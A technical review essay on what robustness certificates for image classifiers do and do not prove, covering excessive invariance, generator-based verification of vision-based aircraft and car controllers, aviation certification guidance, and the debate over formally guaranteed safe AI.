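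The relationship was reversed for one network, which had also been trained on unrelated pictures so that it would give them low confidence. Standard detectors worked very well on this network, scoring at least 97%, but a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a CIFAR-10 picture in only 19% of comparisons. At the radius where 95% of the traffic signs still had certificates, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures did too. A label can evidently be stable even when the network has low confidence in it.

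Results were better on handwriting, where digits had larger certified radii than Japanese characters in 87% to 94% of comparisons. For one network, the certified radius did slightly better than all four standard detectors. Because the results depend so much on the training and the data, Franco and colleagues sensibly recommend running a separate detector for unfamiliar pictures alongside the certificates.

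Cullen and colleagues point out that a picture an attacker has already manipulated can also receive a certificate.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Even if the classifier is right about the original picture, a constant answer is wrong wherever a perturbation turns the picture into something else. This can happen on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, where the black background can brighten to 0.4 and the white strokes can fade to 0.6. That is enough to weaken one stroke and sketch in another. At a radius of 0.5, every digit could become the same uniform grey.

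In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether people would change their labels for such pictures. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

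| L-infinity radius | New label, altered by program | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team gave the pictures altered at radius 0.4 to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. The network kept the original label for 96% of the 100 pictures altered by program, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. On the 50 pictures edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof contained no error, since it promised only that the network's answer would stay constant, and the alterations had changed the right answer.

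Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, because the classifier ignores changes that alter what the picture shows. Mangal and colleagues argue that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, which assumes that true labels stay the same within the radius. On MNIST, true labels can change within a radius of 0.4, so the 87% figure doesn't limit how far an attacker can reduce accuracy.

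A classifier can have this fault and still do well on the test set because MNIST's digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains few pictures halfway between a 3 and a 5. Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between classes, but only for the pictures in the dataset, and people can recognise many digits that the dataset leaves out.

Choosing a better radius only partly solves the problem. Shifting a picture slightly can move it further than a change that turns it into something else, so a radius large enough to include the shifted picture would also include the changed one. A better measure of distance would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a classifier could then always be right by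 giving each picture the label of its nearest example.

In tests, networks trained to resist larger changes agreed less often with people about the altered digits. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training improved agreement, but at large radii these networks still did worse than one with no defence.

The usual radii for photographs are much less likely to include images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, noise of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and changes of 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. These changes are two to four times the radius of 8/255 used in most of the comparisons above. An L2 radius of 1 is even more restrictive. It allows all three colour values to change by 0.5 in one pixel, or by 0.1 in 33 pixels, while replacing a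 goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph took an L2 change of 19.

But some pictures are ambiguous before anyone alters them, so a small change may justify a new label. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines counterexamples from a leading verifier to see how often the new label was reasonable. In one, a carelessly written 0 also looked like a 6, and the network changed its answer to 6.

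There were too many counterexamples to check by hand, so the team ran them through other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted a new label if about 30% of those networks gave it. They report that 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones had legitimate new labels by this standard. These percentages match the counts for one network per dataset at radius 0.03. Combining the counts for all their networks and radii gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

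The team also checked those two networks' counterexamples by hand and reported legitimate answers in 12.86% of them for MNIST and about 5.65% for CIFAR-10, more than the judges had found. The MNIST figure seems slightly too high, since the team's counts imply 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%.

Most counterexamples were therefore real mistakes. Afzal and colleagues argue that ordinary local robustness is too strict and can prevent a verifier from approving a trustworthy network, but their results suggest this effect is small. They changed the test for one MNIST network so that any label the judges accepted for the original picture was allowed throughout the ball. The number of pictures that passed rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993.

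Ambiguity can also make a certificate undesirable. If a digit could be a 1 or a 7, some pictures in its ball may look clearly like a 1 and others clearly like a 7. A classifier certified on that ball must give all of them the same label.

### Whether certificates invite too much trust

Cullen and colleagues argue that the way researchers present certificates encourages people to read "certified" as "secure". Papers often describe the certified radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. That is accurate only if the classifier is right about the picture at the centre. If it is wrong, the nearest picture with a different label may be one it classifies correctly. Someone who hears "guarantee" may decide that no other protection is needed, a result the paper calls "security theater".

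Certified accuracy, the standard score, is the share of pictures that are both certified and correctly labelled. The program that always answers "cat" has certificates for every CIFAR-10 picture but a certified accuracy of only 10%, so anyone comparing published scores would see that it is a poor classifier. Murray also treats this share as the figure that matters before deployment.

Cullen and colleagues accept that academic papers usually assume the true labels are known. Their objection concerns deployed systems, which have no true labels to check against. Their theorem states that a certificate can accompany a right or a wrong answer, so the certificate alone doesn't show whether someone has attacked the image. This is correct even for a classifier that scores well on a test set.

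They go too far in concluding that the only reliable, actionable information a certification method can give is that a picture has no certificate. Murray's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 22% of the pictures with certificates and 60% of those without. Someone who has measured these rates on labelled pictures can use them for new pictures of the same kind. But it is hard to know whether new pictures are of the same kind, and this matters because a certificate gave almost no evidence that the answer was right for Franco's rescaled traffic signs.

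The evidence that users trust certificates too much is also thin. Cullen and colleagues infer that they do from phrases such as "certified guarantee" and from an analogy with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. They don't report a study of people who use certificates. The concern is still plausible, and they are right that non-specialists can't be expected to work out the missing premises.

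Researchers could reduce the risk with little extra work by also reporting how many wrong answers get certificates, since certified accuracy leaves these out. Murray's CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 36%, and another 10% of the test images have certificates for the wrong label.

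## What verifying a perception model would require

To verify a system is to prove that it meets a specification for every input in a stated domain. For a network f, such a proof usually has the form

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

P is a condition on the input, which sets the domain, and Q is a condition on the output. In a local robustness certificate, P limits the input to the norm ball around one picture, and Q requires the classifier to output that picture's label. The certificate verifies this property, but nothing in the specification refers to cats, roads or pedestrians.

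A perception model turns sensor data such as images into statements about the world, for example "there is a pedestrian ahead". Verifying one would mean proving that its statements are true under all the conditions where it has to work. For most perception tasks, nobody knows how to state this requirement formally.

### Written rules for aircraft

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has a specification that people can read. Its network takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

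The engineers who designed the system wrote rules for it, including one that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. "Directly ahead" translates into a narrow range of angles, and the rest of the condition can be written as ranges just as easily, so P is a box in five dimensions. An engineer can judge whether the rule is sensible without knowing anything about the network.

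The rules cover only part of what the network does. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine rules. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) counts ten and points out that nobody has formally verified that such a network agrees with its intended policy everywhere. Rules about single advisories also don't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input, and reported that a neural-network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe.

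### Why "pedestrian" is hard to specify

For a pedestrian detector, Q is simply that the detector reports a pedestrian, and P is that the image shows one. P is hard to specify because a pedestrian may be wearing a raincoat, pushing a pram or standing half hidden behind a van, while a poster of a person is not a pedestrian. A program that could decide P for every possible array of pixels would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, conclude that a formal specification of this kind is impossible.

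Cordeiro and colleagues write that the most common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples. For images, these regions are usually norm balls, and almost no new photograph falls inside one.

The opposite approach is to let P include the whole input cube. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this always produces counterexamples, but that experts reject them because the images, some of which have no texture, are so unlike anything a camera records. A useful domain has to exclude such images, which makes it much smaller than the cube, but it still has to be much larger than a set of norm balls.

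### Using a second network to define the condition

Cheng and colleagues tried to learn the missing condition from examples. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and suggests the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The output condition is a simple inequality. For the input condition, they trained a small extra network, called a characterizer, to recognise right-hand bends.

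The characterizer takes as input the values of units near the end of the Audi network, not the image itself. The steering output also depends on these values. The verifier searches for any combination of them that makes the characterizer output "right-hand bend" while the Audi network steers far left. It can ignore the earlier layers, so the number of pixels no longer matters.

If the verifier allows every combination of values, it has the same problem as with the whole input cube. The team therefore recorded the values that occurred on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and looked for violations only within the ranges of those values. If a unit's values had ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, the proof would hold only while they stayed in that range, and a monitor in the car would have to give a warning whenever they left it.

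With these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there, which would also take the car off the road. For some other conditions, such as vehicles in neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. They suspect that the later layers had already discarded the information.

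The proof covers only images that the characterizer classifies as showing a right-hand bend. If 10% of images show such a bend and the characterizer misses one in twenty of them, the proof leaves out bends that make up 0.5% of all images. These images are few, but they could easily be the ones with fog or deep shadow, where the steering is also most likely to fail.

### Generating the images from the scene

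Serrano and colleagues start from the scene instead of the image. Their perception network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They describe the scene with two numbers, the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line, and train a second network, called a decoder, to draw the image a camera would record at each d and θ. Joining the two networks gives a function that takes a scene and returns the perception network's estimate. With g for the decoder and f for the perception network, the property is

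for all d and θ in a given range: |f(g(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

Because this formula includes the true distance d, its proof establishes that the answer is correct to within 25 centimetres, which a local robustness proof does not. Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets also use a generator, but each set starts from a single photograph, whereas this decoder generates the whole scene.

The team trained both networks on 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and ran a verifier on each.

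| Experiment | Cells | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact line, error below 0.25 m | 400 | 55% | 14% | 32% |
| Line with a gap of varying width, error below 0.5 m | 242 | 37% | 36% | 27% |

The first experiment took 208 hours. Each counterexample includes the car's distance from the line and its angle, so an engineer learns where the network fails. Here the network failed when the car was close to the line at some angles and about three metres from it at others.

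The proofs cover every distance and angle in the proved cells, but in the first experiment the decoder generates only one image for each position. The proofs don't cover rain, shadows or worn paint unless someone adds them, as Serrano and colleagues did with the broken line in the second experiment. They acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the decoder.

### Steering along a runway

An error of 25 centimetres may be harmless on a wide road and serious on a narrow bridge, so it is often more useful to prove something about where the vehicle ends up. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing sends images to a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then

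φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees.

The team trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's position p, its heading θ and two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of the dashed centre line is in view. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce. The team then used this range and the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could move to next.

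Suppose the aircraft is pointing 1 to 1.5 degrees away from the centre line, and the network estimates p to be between 1.8 and 2.4 metres and θ between 0.5 and 2 degrees. The steering angle then lies between −2.7 and −1.6 degrees. At the taxiing speed of five metres per second, the heading changes by roughly the steering angle each second, so after one second the heading is between about −1.7 and 0 degrees, and the aircraft has turned back towards the centre. Repeating the calculation cell by cell covers every path the aircraft could take, and some it couldn't, because the bounds are conservative.

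Katz and colleagues proved two properties of the aircraft without having to specify in pixels what a runway looks like. It stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small, and it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if that error is below 10 degrees.

The generator does that job, but only for a narrow range of images. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) also lists the simplifications that made the proof possible. The original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, but the verified system used grey images with 128 values. A smaller network, trained to imitate the original generator, replaced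 it.

### Requirements for automatic braking

We can also use a proof about a whole system to work out how accurate its perception has to be. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Full braking slows it by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 25.2 metres to stop. The controller brakes fully once the camera system estimates the distance at 30 metres or less. It receives 20 estimates a second, so the car can travel one more metre before the controller reacts. The car will stop in time as long as the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than the remaining 3.8 metres.

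This limit is an example of a perception contract, which states how wrong a perception model may be in each situation. Engineers don't need to define what an obstacle looks like to prove that the car stops if the model satisfies the contract. But to show that the model satisfies it, they again need to know which images the camera can produce at each distance.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "embedding gap". Requirements concern things such as speeds and switches, but a network receives only lists of numbers. A switch might be stored as 0 or 1, while the verifier also allows every value in between, such as 0.97, which matches no switch position. A full proof has to cover the network, the program around it, and the conversion from real quantities to numbers and back.

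*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) reports the most advanced result on automatic braking. It verified a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, with the starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. The verifier first simulates many starts in each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on everywhere the car could go. It can also work backwards from a crash to check that no state leading to one is reachable. This backward step alone settled 3,774 cells.

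| Generator and images | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe start found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier generator, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Deciding every cell of the grey version took 1,043 hours of computation on graphics processors. In the colour version, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. An unsafe start doesn't always mean that perception failed, since a car that starts too fast and too close to the obstacle will hit it regardless of the camera's output.

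The proof that settles every cell relies on the earlier, less realistic generator. On a standard image-similarity scale where 1 means identical, that generator's grey images scored 0.449 against held-out images from the simulator. The team's own generators scored 0.713 for grey images and 0.823 for colour. They also have settings for physical conditions such as lighting, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers.

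The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original. In about ten hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a simple network but only 10 with a network of the original design and size. The network of the original design had less than half the average error, 0.17 metres compared with 0.38. For now, an engineer may have to choose between a more accurate perception model and one that is easier to verify.

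### From generated images to real ones

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and the camera in their experiments was simulated. Katz and colleagues measured how closely their generator could reproduce runway images by finding the generated image closest to each training image. Such measurements help compare generators, but they don't prove that a generator can produce something close to every image a camera might record.

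Norm-ball certificates could help to close this gap. Suppose that every real image taken at a given position lies within a distance r of some generated image for that position, and that the perception model's answer stays accurate throughout a ball of radius r around every generated image. The answer is then accurate for the real images too. Robustness would then support a proof of correctness, because the generator's settings supply the true answer. Katz and colleagues suggest future work that combines generated variation with pixel noise.

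At present r looks too large. The colour generator of Akinwande and colleagues has a typical error of 0.118 per value, which over 3,072 values is an L2 distance of about 6.5. If their pixel values run from −1 to 1, the distance on the scale used here would be half that, which is still more than three times the largest radius in the usual L2 tests of Lipschitz networks. The first supposition is also an assumption about the world, which a proof about networks can't establish.

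Another approach is to measure how well such assumptions hold where the system is used. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) starts from proofs that depend on probabilistic assumptions about the perception model's errors. These assumptions can fail in a new environment, so the paper proposes measuring their validity there. It tests the method on two simple problems, following a series of waypoints and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The result is a probabilistic statement, which is weaker than the runway proof but more clearly connected to the place where the system operates.

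### Runway markings and road signs

When engineers can write down an object's exact shape, they don't need to learn the generator. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, January 2026) presents a method that uses this to estimate a camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object such as a runway marking or a stop sign. The method describes the object as a set of polygons, calculates where a camera with known optics would see each corner, and fills in the pixels between them. This produces a black-and-white image for any pose, and a network trained on such images comes with a guaranteed limit on its error.

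The guarantee holds only if the whole object is in view, the camera stays within a stated range of poses, and the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a limited amount of pixel noise. Different poses that give the same image must also be close together. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a marking 3 metres wide appears 50 pixels wide from 60 metres away and 49 pixels wide from 61.2 metres. With images in whole pixels, no method could reliably tell apart two distances much closer together than these. A square sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so the method has to exclude some of its orientations.

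Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on images of a traffic sign from an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness, and the estimates agreed with the guaranteed limit. This is probably the closest thing to a correctness proof for a real camera, and it is possible because a stop sign, unlike a pedestrian, has a standard shape.

Aircraft landing is a promising use, since runway markings are also standardised. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images, describes earlier work that applied formal verification to networks that locate key points for estimating an aircraft's pose. It accurately describes this work as providing "robustness guarantees" for the perception stage, but such guarantees don't establish that the key points are in the right place.

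### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have both published initial guidance on certifying AI. "Certifying" here means approving a system for use, which is a much broader judgement than issuing a robustness certificate. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the guidance calls for measurable limits on how much worse a model does on new data, verification of the model's requirements against a formal specification, and evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain. This domain covers the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including rare ones.

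By this account, robustness is only one of the things a developer must verify. Proving that a landing system's answers are stable would not show that they meet the requirements. The required robustness must also hold across the whole operating domain, which is more than a set of norm balls covers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that testing can't fill the gap because tests cannot show that errors are absent. For this reason, DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aerospace systems, treats testing as only one part of verification. Yet developers often assess a neural network only by its results on held-out data. EASA's proposed guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, is meant to address this. Defining the operating domain also lets a system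 monitor whether it is still in conditions it is qualified for.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is narrower. According to its title, it covers a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, which is one of the properties a regulator might want to see.

An operating domain is easier to write down than a definition of a pedestrian, because it can consist of ranges for visibility, distance and approach angle. But these ranges describe conditions in the world, so to turn them into a P that a verifier can use, someone still has to work out which images a camera could record in those conditions.

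### The debate about proofs of AI safety

Researchers in AI safety disagree about a much more ambitious use of formal verification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that powerful AI systems and dangerous machines should come with mathematical proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Omohundro and Tegmark, sets out a framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system's behaviour against both.

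*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a broken transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson also points out that developers of self-driving cars use formal methods on simplified models of the road, and that no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

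Dickson expects the models to be even harder to build for the threats that worry AI safety researchers most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating years of its effects on a human body, but in 2022 researchers could simulate only 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's starting state. Someone would then have to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its hardware. A similar problem arises in software, where the program that runs can differ from the network's formula.

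A comment published with the post objects that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anyone. The objection holds for a list of forbidden sequences, which someone can write down in advance, like the ACAS Xu rules. But "harmful to humans" is harder to specify, more like "shows a pedestrian", and a harmful sequence missing from the list would pass the check.

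Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design new ones to be provably safe. Omohundro also argues that physics and engineering already have precise models to build on, and correctly predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted that it would soon help enough with models and specifications, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

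In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that if a proof depends on a model of the world, the developer has to convince everyone that the model is accurate, which only moves the original problem. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several methods but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

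Some of the talk's technical claims are too strong for image classifiers. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant in practice. But LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, was designed for quick certification, and Murray's search found no false certificates at the usual radii for networks that nobody had tampered with. These results support Omohundro's argument for designing systems with proofs in mind, but they concern local robustness, which is unusually easy to specify.

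Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is imprecise, but a proof can rely on that limit if it is true. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a more cautious controller when they don't match.

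Other participants dispute what the proposal promises. Dickson says its supporters want a guaranteed failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim may be a proven upper limit on the failure rate. A commenter on Ammann's post finds it "risible" to think that anyone can build models that are both safe to rely on and precise enough to be useful. The commenter likes the idea of monitoring but points out that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary.

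Perception is a good test of Ammann's argument. The input cube certainly includes every image the camera could record, but it is useless as a camera model because it also includes images for which no sensible requirement could hold. The generators of Katz and Akinwande are small enough to give useful proofs, but nobody can show that they include every real image. Santa Cruz and colleagues come closest to combining useful proofs with full coverage, for flat objects of known shape and with a limit on the noise. Dickson therefore seems right about perception at present, though these results also show that more cases are becoming provable.

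### Whether anyone confuses robustness with safety

None of these participants treats a robustness certificate as a proof of safe behaviour. They disagree about whether anyone can build adequate world models and specifications, and norm balls are barely part of that debate.

The clearest example of loose wording is in an older technical paper, *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018). A reader who saw only the title could expect much more than the method proves. The paper begins with the lack of formal guarantees that perception systems are correct, and presents its method as a contribution to solving that problem. The method proves that a network gives one image the same label after every shift, change of scale or change of brightness within a chosen range, which is a semantic certificate. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested it on a network for MNIST digits.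 A network can satisfy their definition even if it mislabels the original image.

Even so, their abstract calls the property local robustness, and the definition is explicit. Serrano and colleagues write that local robustness "tells us nothing" about which images in general a network will handle correctly. Katz and colleagues turned to generated images partly because bounded pixel noise doesn't cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks.
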